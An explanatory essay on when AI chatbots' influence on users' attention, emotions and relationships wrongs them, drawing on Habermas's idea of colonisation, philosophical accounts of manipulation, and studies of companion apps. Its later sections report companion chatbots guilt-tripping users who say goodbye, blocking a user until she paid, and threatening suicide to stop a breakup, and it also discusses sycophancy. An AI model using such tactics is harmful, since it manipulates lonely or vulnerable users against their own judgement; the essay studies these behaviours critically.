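# AI influence on human attention, emotion and relationships, and where it stops being legitimate

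## The question, and six cases to test answers on

Conversational AI systems affect what people pay attention to, how they feel and whom they spend their time with. The effect can be incidental, as when a tool for drafting letters also cheers up its user, or it can be what the company is selling, as with apps that offer friendship or romance. Philosophers, psychologists, regulators and the companies themselves disagree about when such effects wrong the people affected. The question now matters to more people, because the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

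The word "influence" is neutral and covers any effect of one party's conduct on what another attends to, feels, believes, values or does. A doctor who explains a diagnosis influences her patient, and a swindler influences his mark. Influence is legitimate when it does not wrong the person influenced, and the dispute is over what it takes to meet that standard. A chatbot's replies count as conduct here, whether or not anyone could blame a chatbot. Its influence also involves the company that chose how to train and sell it and the user, who may have asked for exactly what he got.

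### Three questions

People who argue about AI companions are often answering different questions. One says that an app played a dirty trick on a lonely woman, and another replies that she is an adult and the state should leave her alone. Both may be right, since the first is judging what the app did and the second is objecting to a ban.

Judging a single act means asking whether a particular message, sent at a particular moment, wronged the person who received it. The answer depends mostly on the exchange itself: whether the message was true, what its designers wanted from it, what the user had asked for, and what she understood. Harm doesn't settle the question. A lie may wrong the user even if she never acts on it, and she isn't wronged by an honest warning that ruins her evening.

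A pattern over years is harder to judge. Friendships seldom end over one cancelled dinner, and each cancellation may have had a good reason. Someone who finds after three years that he has nobody to call has lost something, but that doesn't mean anyone wronged him. A wrong can usually be traced to what a particular person did at a particular time, and people also drift away from their friends when they have children or move to another city. Transcripts cannot settle this. A researcher would have to follow people over time and compare their lives with the lives they would otherwise have led. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study of conversations with the company's chatbot, acknowledges that its logs do not show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the person would have asked instead.

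A further question is whether a legislature, or a developer writing rules for its own product, should prohibit the act or the pattern. Many wrongs are legal. No statute stops a man from flattering his aunt for her money, because enforcing one would mean policing private conversation and would also penalize nephews whose affection is sincere. Rules can also forbid acts that are not wrong in the particular case. Some hospitals bar their doctors from taking any gifts from drug companies, even gifts that would not have affected their decisions, because neither the hospital nor the doctor can reliably tell which those are. Prohibition also comes in degrees, from a warning or a default setting that the user can switch off to an age limit or an outright ban.

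The three answers can differ. Someone might hold that a message was wrong, that the habit it was part of did no damage, and that a law against it would be a mistake. Arguments go wrong when they move from "the state should not ban this" to "nobody was wronged", or from "something was lost" to "somebody must have taken it".

### Why "no influence" cannot be the standard

Any AI system that talks to people affects them, so it cannot be required to leave them as it finds them. Every reply has a length and a tone, and either ends with a question or does not. A cheerful answer lifts the mood a little, and a curt one lowers it. Refusing to answer also has effects. A man who writes about his grief and receives only a helpline number will react to that.

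Human relationships are never free of influence either. Children get their language, their tastes and much of their conscience from adults who never asked permission. Friends persuade each other to take holidays or leave marriages. Even the judgement adults use to resist some influences came from earlier ones, such as teachers, books and family arguments. A person who had never been influenced would have nothing to judge by, and so would hardly be independent.

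An objection to some piece of AI influence therefore has to name a feature that sets it apart from ordinary influence. Effectiveness is not enough, since sound arguments are effective too. Strong feeling and money are not enough on their own either, since a woman who shouts at her brother for driving drunk is working on his shame, and therapists charge for their time. Some writers look at the means and ask whether the influence is manipulation, commonly understood as influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Others follow the German social theorist Jürgen Habermas and ask whether foreign goals have taken over a part of life, which he called colonisation. Others ask whether the person would endorse the change on reflection, or whether she can still manage without the system.

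### The systems, and how many people turn to them for company

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a statistical system that developers train on vast amounts of text until it can continue whatever it receives in a fitting way.

Companion apps put a character on top of such a model. Electronic Specifier's *Four in five young people in the UK* lists human-like avatars, personalities that users can adjust and long-term memory as the usual features, and names Replika, Character.ai and Nomi among the popular services.

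Memory means the software stores details from earlier conversations and supplies them to the model in later ones, so a reply can mention the user's sick dog by name. Personalisation means fitting replies to one user, based on these stored details or on instructions the user writes.

Developers also train models on ratings. Paid raters, or users who press a thumbs-up button, mark the answers they prefer, and training makes similar answers more likely. Raters tend to like accuracy and clarity, but they also tend to like agreement. This is one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when that makes its advice worse.

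The division between assistants and companions is loose, because any chatbot can be a companion if someone uses it as one. General-purpose products also reach far more people. Pew Research Center found that 44% of American adults use ChatGPT and 3% use Character.ai. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) studied Reddit discussions to learn why people take their troubles to a language model. It found that people like that the model is always available, lets them stay anonymous, does not judge them and does not leave them feeling like a burden. As the researchers acknowledge, people who post on Reddit about their chatbots are not representative of all users, so the study is better evidence of what the reasons are than of how common each one is.

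Estimates of how many people use AI in this way range from 4% to a third, mostly because researchers asked different questions. Pew asked the narrowest question. In its survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026, 10% said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% said they use them for companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports that 20% of adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over.

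Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classes 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". The polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 of these adults online in May 2026, and counted respondents as companion users if they had used a language model in the past six months for any of seven purposes. These include romantic chat and company when lonely, but also entertainment, so the figure covers many people who wouldn't usually be described as having a companion. Only 31% of the group regard their AI as a friend, which is about 8% of adult internet users and much closer to Pew's figures.

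The widest survey of young people comes from the polling firm Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, which questioned 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. A third had used AI as company or as a friend. Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* explains that this figure is the median across countries and counts anyone who had done so even once. In 14 of the countries, the respondents were online volunteers and not a random sample, according to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026). Those who use AI for company also report more loneliness, but the survey cannot show which leads to which.

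How often people use AI for emotional purposes matters more for any worry about habits. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, reports a survey of 2,028 people in the UK. A third had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, but 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

All of these are people's own reports. Company logs don't rely on self-report, but they have other weaknesses. From a random sample of a million conversations with Claude in March and April 2026, Anthropic kept about 639,000, one for each user. An automatic classifier found that roughly 6% of these asked for personal guidance, meaning advice on what the user should do in his own life. Relationships were the topic in 12% of those. An earlier study by Anthropic had put romantic and sexual roleplay at under 0.1% of conversations. The figures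 describe one company's users, and they count conversations, so someone who mostly asks about spreadsheets and once a month asks about his marriage will probably not show up. The evidence suggests that a small minority of adults regularly turn to AI for comfort or company, that the share is several times higher among the young, and that many more people have tried it.

### Six cases

Averages say little about whether anyone was wronged. For that the details matter, and six invented cases supply them.

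THE FAREWELL. A woman types "good night" to her companion app. The app replies that it has something to confess, but maybe it should wait until tomorrow.

THE COACH. A smoker who has tried and failed to quit asks a chatbot to coach him forcefully, reproaching him when he slips and playing on his pride and fears. The chatbot does this, and he quits.

THE LONG EVENING. A man asks an assistant for a recipe. The conversation moves on to other topics, and ninety minutes later he is still chatting happily.

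THE WIDOWER. An old man who lives alone talks to an AI every night and is happier for it. He has no family or friends within reach, and if he stopped talking to the AI, no human company would take its place.

THE DRAFTED MESSAGES. A woman lets an assistant write everything she sends her partner, from birthday wishes to apologies after a quarrel. The messages are kind, and she agrees with what they say.

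**The slow drift.** Over three years, a person sees friends less and less and spends more of their evenings talking with an AI, though nothing seems lost in any single week.

The cases differ in ways that help separate the three questions. THE FAREWELL depends on a single message that someone can quote and judge. In THE SLOW DRIFT, a fair reader might not object to any one sentence in a complete transcript of the three years. The smoker asked for the pressure he got, whereas the man with the recipe asked only for help with dinner and was never told anything false. In THE WIDOWER, much depends on whether the alternative is the company of a daughter who visits or silence. THE DRAFTED MESSAGES involves a partner who reads what the assistant wrote but may never have opened the app.

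These cases are close to ordinary life. In the Elon University survey, 27% of the companion users said their bot sometimes wants to keep them talking. Women in their twenties told the sociologist James Muldoon, whose book *Love Machines* is discussed in an Irish Times column, that they could tell when an AI had written a boyfriend's farewell letter.

Real relationships can also combine several of these cases. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts, whom Tait calls Vera, who began using AI in 2023 to work out the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025, she and a customised version of Claude had declared their love for each other. Vera had not set out to find a companion and said "it just kind of happened". She has a husband, but he works long hours, and her friends and family live in another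 country. She told Tait that her alternatives were talking to herself or to the dogs.

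## What "colonising" a part of life means

In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Jürgen Habermas describes colonisation as the takeover of a part of life by goals foreign to it. The activity continues but serves those goals. This can happen without lies or threats, which makes the idea attractive to people who feel that something is wrong with AI companions but can't point to a trick.

### Habermas's account

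Suppose a father wants his teenage daughter home by eleven. He can give her reasons: the last bus is dangerous, they agreed on eleven last month, and he lies awake worrying. She can answer that the bus is safe, that the rule is unfair, or that he isn't worried and just dislikes her boyfriend. These answers dispute, in turn, the truth of what he says, its rightness and his sincerity. Habermas thinks every speaker lays claim to all three. He calls settling things this way communicative action, which aims at understanding. If the father offers her twenty euros instead, he is aiming at success, and it no longer matters what she thinks of his reasons. Habermas calls this strategic action. He reserves "instrumental action" for pursuing success by acting on things rather than people, though other writers often use "instrumental" for both.

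The lifeworld is the shared background of meanings, norms and personal ties that people rely on, and renew, when they talk to reach understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, Habermas also uses the word for the areas where such talk predominates, such as family life and civil society. The system is the economy and the state bureaucracy, which coordinate people through money and power. Habermas calls money and power steering media because they direct behaviour without people having to reach a shared understanding. For example, a shopper can get a loaf by paying for it, without convincing the baker that she deserves it.

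Habermas accepts the use of money and administration for tasks like feeding a city, which people could not coordinate by discussion alone. He objects when they take over work that only talk can do, such as passing on a culture or keeping up personal ties. The lifeworld then shrinks, and people become less able to maintain it.

Hospitals are an example from before AI. Once people see healthcare as merchandise, hospital managers can turn away a patient who cannot pay without feeling qualms, because they see only a transaction. The wards and the doctors are still there, but nobody asks what the healthy owe the sick. Habermas's own main example was more benevolent. Scheuerman notes that he called "juridification", the spread of legal regulation into new areas of life, the "model case" of colonisation. He meant welfare law, under which officials who want to help a family have to turn its troubles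 into categories on a form. Habermas later withdrew the claim that this was the model case, but he kept the general diagnosis. As both examples show, colonisation does not depend on anyone's bad intentions.

Habermas's theory has two weaknesses that matter here. The sociologist Hans Joas objected that every area of life contains many kinds of action. Bank clerks make friends at work, for example, and couples bargain over the washing-up, so money or bargaining in a relationship doesn't prove that anything has taken it over. The philosopher Herbert Schnädelbach pointed out that explaining how a society functions does not justify a moral judgement about it. The theory can show that a practice has decayed and that people suffer as a result, but showing that they were wronged requires a further argument.

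### The argument that ChatGPT colonises conversation

Martineau, Berlinski and Rowe (2026), in *ChatGPT, a colonialist agent of lifeworlds*, apply the theory to chatbots. They argue that an exchange with ChatGPT can only be instrumental, because the program does not understand what it produces and cannot vouch for it. As people use it for more of their lives, they get used to such exchanges and struggle with talk that has no instrumental purpose. Their example is romance, where a chatbot tailored to the user's preferences is a much easier partner than a human. In their view, the loss of non-instrumental talk harms democracy, because citizens build a common world through it. Martineau and colleagues add that the illusion of real conversation makes the loss harder to see, and they want people to confine these systems to clearly defined instrumental uses.

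This extends Habermas's idea in a way that isn't obvious, because money and power replace language, whereas a chatbot produces it. In *The Tasks of a Critical Theory of Society*, Habermas put television and the other mass media in a separate class from money and power, because they condense and spread communication without replacing it. He thought they could serve either control or criticism. Chatbots don't fit that class well either. *Critical Perspectives On Communicative AI* (Hepp, Couldry and colleagues, 2024) describes them as becoming participants in communication, while earlier media only carried it between people.

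Habermas's account of the bureaucratic-socialist states of his time offers a closer precedent. Their administrations staged public discussion, and he described the result as a sham in which "the system is draped out as the lifeworld". A subscription service that calls its customer "darling" does something similar for commercial reasons.

### Can talk with a chatbot only be instrumental?

Martineau and colleagues call ChatGPT a "stochastic parrot". The phrase, from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, describes a program that strings words together by probability without understanding their meaning. A contributor to Alternatives Humanitaires, a journal on humanitarian work, still defended this view in 2026, arguing that all such a chatbot does is predict an output from statistics.

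The problem with this argument is that "it predicts the next word" describes a model's output but not the process that makes one word likelier than another. Predicting the last line of a detective story is easier if you have worked out who did it. A program that only recombined stored phrases should fail on new questions, yet chatbots often find the mistake in a proof that a student has just made up. Developers also train models on people's ratings, so models don't learn only by predicting existing text. None of this shows that a chatbot understands as a person does, but it does mean that calling one a "parrot" can't settle whether it understands.

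Martineau and colleagues also say that ChatGPT is biased, contradicts itself over time and is unaware of where its judgements come from. These faults do not prove insincerity, because many people have them too. Someone who changes their mind every week and cannot explain a prejudice may still mean everything they say.

Monti (2026) gives a better argument for much the same conclusion in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*. Monti also describes language models as statistical, but his main point is about the speaker's place in the world. People who make claims deal with the things they talk about, belong to a community whose norms they invoke, and can be sincere because they have feelings that their words can match. Monti argues that chatbots have none of this and cannot revise the guidelines their developers impose. If a developer bans a word, the chatbot cannot challenge the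 ban and get it lifted.

The claim about feelings is contested, and better technology may weaken the point about guidelines. The point about answering for what one says is stronger, because it would hold even for a model that understood language perfectly. A friend who says "I'm sorry, I won't do that again" takes on an obligation that others can hold her to. The same sentence from a chatbot creates no obligation, and the company may replace the model next month.

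The argument survives without the parrot comparison, but in a weaker form. Monti's reasoning shows that a chatbot cannot be a full partner in communicative action, but not that the user's side of the exchange is instrumental. Habermas classifies an action by the actor's aim, and a man who tells a chatbot about his late wife may want only to be understood. Fuchs, in *Reason and Communication*, questions the division between communicative and strategic action. Habermas would class a death threat as strategic, but Fuchs points out that it conveys meaning and draws a reply, and sees no reason to deny that it is communication. Talk with a chatbot is still one-sided, which makes it a poor substitute for some conversations, but it harms the lifeworld only if people use it as a substitute.

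### Habit, room for talk, and democracy

Martineau and colleagues reason from the properties of the technology, but whether people lose the skill of ordinary conversation depends on what users do. Someone accustomed to an AI partner that never sulks may find a human one exhausting. A shy person may practise with an AI and then phone a relative. The effect also depends on how much people use these systems, and the AI Security Institute's survey found that few use AI for emotional purposes every day.

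The claim that room for real talk shrinks assumes that time with a chatbot replaces time with people, when it may replace time watching television. Much human conversation was also already instrumental, and the lifeworld loses nothing when a chatbot replaces a call to the gas company. But a couple who used to spend an hour talking about their day lose a good deal if each of them now tells a chatbot instead. We can't distinguish between these cases using figures for total use.

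The step to democracy is the longest, because a woman can have an AI boyfriend and still attend every council meeting. Monti describes a more plausible route, which doesn't require anyone to talk less. People work out what they want in words they have picked up from others. A woman who stops lending her sister money may think of herself as selfish or as "setting boundaries", and the description she uses will affect what she does next. Chatbots now supply such words to a great many people, and developers and expert users can influence which ones. Monti calls this value capture and sees a risk of domination in it. The studies he cites found that the values models express vary erratically with language and context. That makes a uniform push in one direction unlikely for now, but it also suggests that whoever sets up the context has considerable power.

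Habermas was less gloomy about mass media than his teachers had been, partly because people talk to each other about what they have seen and often reject it. That defence may be weaker against chatbots, because two neighbours can argue about a programme they both watched, but each has had a different conversation with ChatGPT that the other hasn't seen.

### Taking data is something else

The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias use the term "data colonialism" for the way companies extract and appropriate data about people's lives, much as earlier colonisers took land and labour. Martineau and colleagues acknowledge this risk but treat conversation as a separate domain.

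Collecting data about a part of life and changing how people live it can each happen without the other. A smart electricity meter may send a company a detailed record of when a family gets up and goes to bed without changing how they talk at breakfast. An AI companion that runs entirely on the user's own computer might take the place of his friends even though it gives its maker no data, so a privacy law that dealt with the meter could do nothing about the companion.

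### Who the coloniser is

The title of the article by Martineau and colleagues presents ChatGPT as the colonialist. This conflicts with their argument that ChatGPT understands nothing, since something without understanding can hardly intend to colonise anything. Black and Johanssen (2025), in *The Subject of AI*, argue that ChatGPT is better seen as shaped by its developers and users than as an independent, quasi-human agent.

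Habermas would have blamed the system. In his account, the economy works without people intending or noticing it, and a firm's employees serve its profits whatever their own aims. This explains why companies with different founders and mission statements might end up with similar products, but it holds nobody responsible. In *The Critique of Power*, Honneth found a second model in Habermas's writings, in which groups struggle over norms and an unequal distribution of power. He objected that *The Theory of Communicative Action* favours the first model, which has no agents. The second model allows a critic to name the companies, as Fuchs does when he writes about the American and Chinese "digital giants" that dominate online markets.

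If a public library ran the same model, with no subscriptions to sell and no reason to care whether anyone came back, old people might still talk to it instead of to each other. That would be a loss, but no foreign goal would have taken over their conversation. The goal therefore comes from outside the model. In commercial products it usually comes from the market, since a company loses income when its users leave for a rival. Somebody at the company still decides what to measure and what to train for, and competitive pressure helps explain that decision but doesn't make it anyone else's. A government that used chatbots to spread its own values would also be a coloniser, though it would work through power rather than money.

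### Two objections

Colonial rule meant conquest, forced labour and mass death, so it can seem frivolous to use the same word for a man who chats too long with an app. Habermas invited this complaint by comparing the demands of the system to "colonial masters coming into a tribal society", in a passage that Carrigan reproduces in *Habermas on colonisation of the lifeworld*. His defenders can fairly reply that the comparison concerns a structure, in which outsiders reorganise local life for purposes the locals cannot fully see, and implies nothing about how much people suffer. Still, the comparison adds no evidence, and every claim in this section would still hold if "takeover" replaced "colonisation". Other work uses the word more literally and makes the link to colonial history part of its claim. Mirca Madianou's *Technocolonialism* (2024) concerns harm done by technology introduced for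 good causes, and Alternatives Humanitaires cites it in arguing that chatbots reproduce the outlook of the privileged, mostly white men in the Global North whose data trained them.

The other objection is that people choose these products, often pay for them, and would be annoyed to hear that they had been colonised. Their choice shows that nobody forced them, and it may show that the product relieves them of talk they never wanted, as when a woman asks a chatbot about her tax return to avoid asking her brother-in-law. But each user chooses only for himself, and many sensible choices may together cause the practice to decay. People also choose based on what they can see, and Habermas held that the effects of colonisation "have to remain hidden" from those who undergo it. Whether consent could make up for this is a separate problem.

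The appeal to hidden effects is dangerous, however, because if users' contentment is taken as proof that the effects are well hidden, no observation could count against the theory. Anyone who claims that a practice has been colonised ought to say what evidence would show that it hasn't been.

### Four conditions that can be checked

Habermas's account yields four conditions that an investigator could look for:

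- The activity serves goals from outside it. Company documents can show this, for example if developers train a companion to meet an engagement target.
- The new activity displaces the original practice. To find out, one has to compare how people spend their time with how they would otherwise have spent it.
- The change is concealed from the people involved. A simple check is to tell users what the product is designed to achieve and see whether they are surprised.
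- Leaving becomes more costly as time passes. Researchers can look at what happens to people who stop, and whether those who stop after three years find it harder than those who stop after three weeks.

Outside goals and displacement make something colonisation. The people affected don't put it right themselves because it is concealed and becomes harder to reverse. Habermas wrote that the growing complexity of the system encroaches on "nonrenewable supplies". Friendships are a little like these supplies, because someone who neglects his friends for long enough may not get them back.

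In THE LONG EVENING, we can't tell from the transcript whether the man's chat served an outside goal, because an assistant trained to prolong conversations and one that wasn't could produce the same ninety minutes. If the company did train for length, he probably doesn't know it, so there is some concealment. But one evening displaces very little. He might have watched a film, and even if he would have phoned his sister, he can phone her tomorrow. He can also leave easily by closing the laptop. This isn't colonisation, though it could become a small part of it if most of his evenings went the same way. The company may still have wronged him by the way it held his attention.

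The widower's case looks worse at first, because he talks to an AI every night and would miss it badly. He wants companionship, but the company that runs the AI wants his subscription, so the AI probably serves an outside goal. He knows that he is talking to an AI, although he may not know what its makers trained it to do. Leaving would be very hard for him, and harder each year. The same is true of a good marriage, so that alone can't count against the AI, but here a company can raise the price or close the service.

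Displacement is missing here, because no human company would take the AI's place if he stopped. The verdict would change if a neighbour began to visit and he sent her away to get back to his screen. It would also change if the council cancelled its visits to lonely pensioners because they now had chatbots, although the council would then be responsible for the displacement. Martineau and colleagues propose limiting chatbots to instrumental uses. As things stand, that rule would end his nightly conversations without giving him anyone else to talk to.

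## When influence becomes manipulation

Colonisation takes months or years, but a single message can be manipulative. If a woman says good night to a companion app and it replies with a hint about a secret, she may feel manipulated, even though nothing in her life has changed yet. Philosophers define manipulation in several ways and disagree about which chatbot messages count. The definition also matters in law, because the EU now bans certain manipulative AI techniques.

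### Persuasion, coercion and the ground between them

Manipulation lies somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion means offering reasons and leaving the other person to judge them, as when a doctor explains what a drug does and what will probably happen without it. Coercion means making threats so serious that nobody could reasonably refuse, as when a robber says "your money or your life."

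The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) illustrates the middle ground between reasoning and force with a man called Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans. He has run out of reasons and is unwilling to force her, but he could still charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, or undermine her confidence until she relies on his judgement. Most people would call at least some of these tactics manipulation.

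Other kinds of influence in the middle ground seem innocent. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Noggle. A man who wears a suit to a job interview gives the interviewers almost no reason to hire him and threatens nobody, but he hardly manipulates them. A definition of manipulation has to distinguish wearing the suit from sulking as Irving does.

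Influence can be manipulative even when some influence is unavoidable. Some defenders of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without forcing them, deny this. A surgeon, for example, has to describe the odds somehow, and some evidence suggests that more patients agree to an operation when told that 90% survive than when told that 10% die. Against this view, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview in a packed subway car. He can't help bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, a chatbot's replies must have some tone, but that doesn't excuse a company that picks whichever tone keeps lonely users online longest.

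### Bypassing reason

According to one account, a manipulator bypasses the target's reasoning. Subliminal advertising as popularly imagined would be a clear example, in which a message flashes by too fast to notice and the audience wants a Coke. Real subliminal advertising probably doesn't work like this, and neither do Irving's tactics. Tonya knows she feels guilty and takes that into account when she decides. A chatbot's user also reads the words before she acts on them, so on a strict reading of this account, chatbots would almost never manipulate anyone.

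A looser version counts any influence that works by non-rational means as manipulation, which is too broad. A smoker may learn nothing new from a photograph of a diseased lung, but putting it on a cigarette packet isn't obviously manipulative. Parents who ask a child how she would feel if somebody took her toy are appealing to her feelings, but they are also teaching her morality.

The philosopher Massimo Renzo has suggested a subtler version, in which the manipulator needs the target's reasoning. He uses it against her by intentionally interfering with her efforts to respond to the reasons she has. This describes Irving well but leaves open which reasons count. A woman chatting with an app at midnight has a reason to sleep and a reason to enjoy herself, and we can't tell whether the app has interfered with her judgement until we know how much weight each reason deserved.

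### Trickery and pressure

Noggle's 1996 account extends the idea of lying from beliefs to emotions and attention. It holds that beliefs should be true, emotions should fit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, gives Othello false beliefs about his wife and then makes him feel a jealousy that nothing she did justified. Guilt trips also count as manipulation when they produce more guilt than the person deserves.

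Philosophers disagree about whose standards determine whether influence is manipulative. A hypochondriac might frighten his friend about a harmless mole. The fear is groundless, but he shares it, so he doesn't seem to be manipulating her. This suggests the test should be whether the influencer himself regards the response he encourages as faulty. That test is hard to apply to a chatbot, which may have no view of its own about what a user ought to fear.

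Defining manipulation as trickery also leaves out the teenager who asks his parents for a new phone forty times in a week, since he hides nothing from them. To cover such cases, other philosophers define manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who lets a patient see that he will be upset if she refuses a drug. She isn't convinced she needs it and could say no, but she takes it because refusing would be awkward.

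Manipulation doesn't require pressure, since Iago can ruin Othello without pressing him to do anything. Most philosophers who write about pressure therefore claim only that it is one way to manipulate. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure doesn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle's newer theory, from 2025, is that both work through mistakes: the victim of a trick has a faulty belief or feeling, and the victim of pressure gives in against her own better judgement. But parents who buy a phone for a nagging child may have sensibly decided that a quiet house is worth the money. Shlomo Cohen, also writing in 2025, doubts that any definition will work. He thinks influences resemble the clear cases of manipulation to varying degrees, with no sharp line between manipulation and everything else.

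### Hidden influence and indifference

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of". Their definition suits online technology. If a website works out when a gambler's resolve is weakest and shows him betting adverts at that hour, he would struggle to discover the influence. Technical researchers have adopted a softer version. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on manipulative tactics in language models, describes manipulation as something that "often operates covertly".

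Manipulation is often but not always hidden, since the teenager who wants a phone hides neither his method nor his aim. Klenk points out that what has to be hidden could be the intended result, the psychological mechanism or the way someone produced the message. If it is the last of these, any unlabelled AI-written text would be manipulative, even a correct bus timetable.

Klenk proposes that manipulators choose a method of influence without caring whether it shows the other person a reason to do, think or feel what the manipulator wants. He imagines a digital health assistant that looks up what a user has bought and replies, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". The shame might remind the user of what his doctor told him. But on Klenk's account, if the developers chose the line only because it changes what people order, they manipulated him, even if the change is good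 for him. This account covers both tricks and pressure, and it doesn't require malice.

Klenk's account of manipulation may also cover some acts of kindness. A woman who tells her friend a silly joke after a funeral wants him to laugh, and she doesn't care whether the joke gives him a reason to feel better. Klenk could reply that her presence is a reason for comfort and that the joke makes her friend notice it. But if a joke can reveal a reason that indirectly, a manipulative business could probably find some reason that its messages reveal.

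### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when people try to end a conversation with a chatbot. They first checked whether users say goodbye or just close the app. In three datasets, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share could exceed half among conversations with many messages. A company that tried to influence users when they said goodbye would therefore reach its most engaged users most often.

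The researchers then tested popular companion apps, including Replika, Chai and Character.ai. They had the language model GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot and say goodbye, then recorded the reply. They found one of six manipulative tactics in the replies to 37% of 1,200 farewells. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), some offered a selfie to arouse curiosity, and others described holding the user back. Because a program played the user, this figure measures what the apps send, not how people respond. The tactics also aren't limited to long relationships, since the simulated user had been talking for only a few minutes.

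De Freitas and colleagues tested manipulative farewells in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The farewells increased engagement after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People usually do very little after saying goodbye, so even that increase may mean only a few more messages. Participants stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

Users' anger at clingy replies is a problem for the claim that manipulation must be hidden. Someone who writes back to complain that a chatbot's reply is clingy has noticed the clinginess, but the reply has still kept her in the conversation. A defender of that claim could say she hasn't noticed that her anger is keeping her there. That may be true of some people, but then whether the reply counts as manipulation depends on how well each user understands herself.

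In a final experiment, the same tactics made participants more likely to feel manipulated, to intend to quit the app and to speak badly of it, especially when the language was coercive or needy. Begging users to stay may therefore hurt a company more than hinting at a secret.

People in long relationships with AI companions report stronger tactics. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had begun a romance with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman decided to delete her app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. Another woman's AI boyfriend blocked her when they argued, and making up with him used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more. When a third told her companion she wanted to break up, it answered, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself."

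Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design these chatbots to hold on to users. Their transcripts show that the chatbots sent such messages, but interviews with users can't show what the designers intended. The researchers also acknowledge that their 16 volunteers may not be typical and chose which excerpts to share. The suicide threat is especially hard to trace to a design decision, because another user had created the companion, basing it on someone in a book who had a mental illness.

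### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

If nobody at the company wanted the chatbot to threaten suicide, it is unclear who, if anyone, manipulated her. The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks a manipulator must aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about how. The aim need not be conscious. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, which seems to be why she sends them, although she would sincerely deny it.

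Even an unconscious aim requires a mind, and philosophers have not settled whether a language model has one. A supporter of Baron's view can instead look for the aim among the people who built the system. That works if a manager ordered the guilt trips, but not for a case in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), in which an engineer builds an algorithm to show Instagram users things that interest them, measured by viewing time and clicks. Without the engineer ever intending it, the algorithm ends up showing them far-right propaganda with adverts for guns, because people who hate the videos watch them as intently as people who like them.

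Other philosophers define manipulation by its effect. Anne Barnhill defines it as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of the relevant ideals, typically against her interests. Allen Wood thinks that even the free market can manipulate people, although it has no mind. These accounts can apply to machines, but they also cover cases that aren't manipulation. In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jessica Pepp and three co-authors describe Jane, who has a superstitious fear of cracks in the pavement. When she mistakes a thin streak of mud for a crack, she acquires a false belief and a needless fear, but the mud hasn't manipulated her.

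The mud example also makes Klenk's account harder to apply to machines. A program that selects videos by viewing time looks indifferent because it takes no account of anyone's reasons, but the same is true of mud. The indifference that matters has to belong to someone who could have cared, such as the developer.

Pepp and colleagues solve the problem by adding the condition that a behaviour's tendency to have that kind of influence must help explain why it occurs. The algorithm meets this condition, since it shows propaganda because that keeps people watching, and it would stop if they lost interest. The mud would look like a crack even if nobody minded cracks, so it doesn't count as manipulation.

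Carroll and colleagues, in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), analyse manipulation along four dimensions: incentives, intent, harm and covertness. A system has an incentive to influence people in a certain way if doing so helps it score well during training on whatever its developers reward. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a model can learn manipulation without any such reward, by imitating human writing that contains it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) discusses a notion of intent that doesn't require consciousness. Under this notion, a system intends an effect if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. This would distinguish a systematic pattern from an accident, but it is hard to say what counts as planning.

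Suppose two apps give the same reply to "good night". One company rewarded its model for keeping users online, while the other trained its model on novels, in which characters often remember something important as they are leaving. The condition proposed by Pepp and colleagues clearly covers the first app, but covers the second less clearly unless the company notices that the reply keeps people talking and leaves it in for that reason. The suicidal boyfriend may be closer to the second app, since he was playing a disturbed character. The fault there would be carelessness, because a company that lets users build such characters for romance can foresee that some of the characters will make threats.

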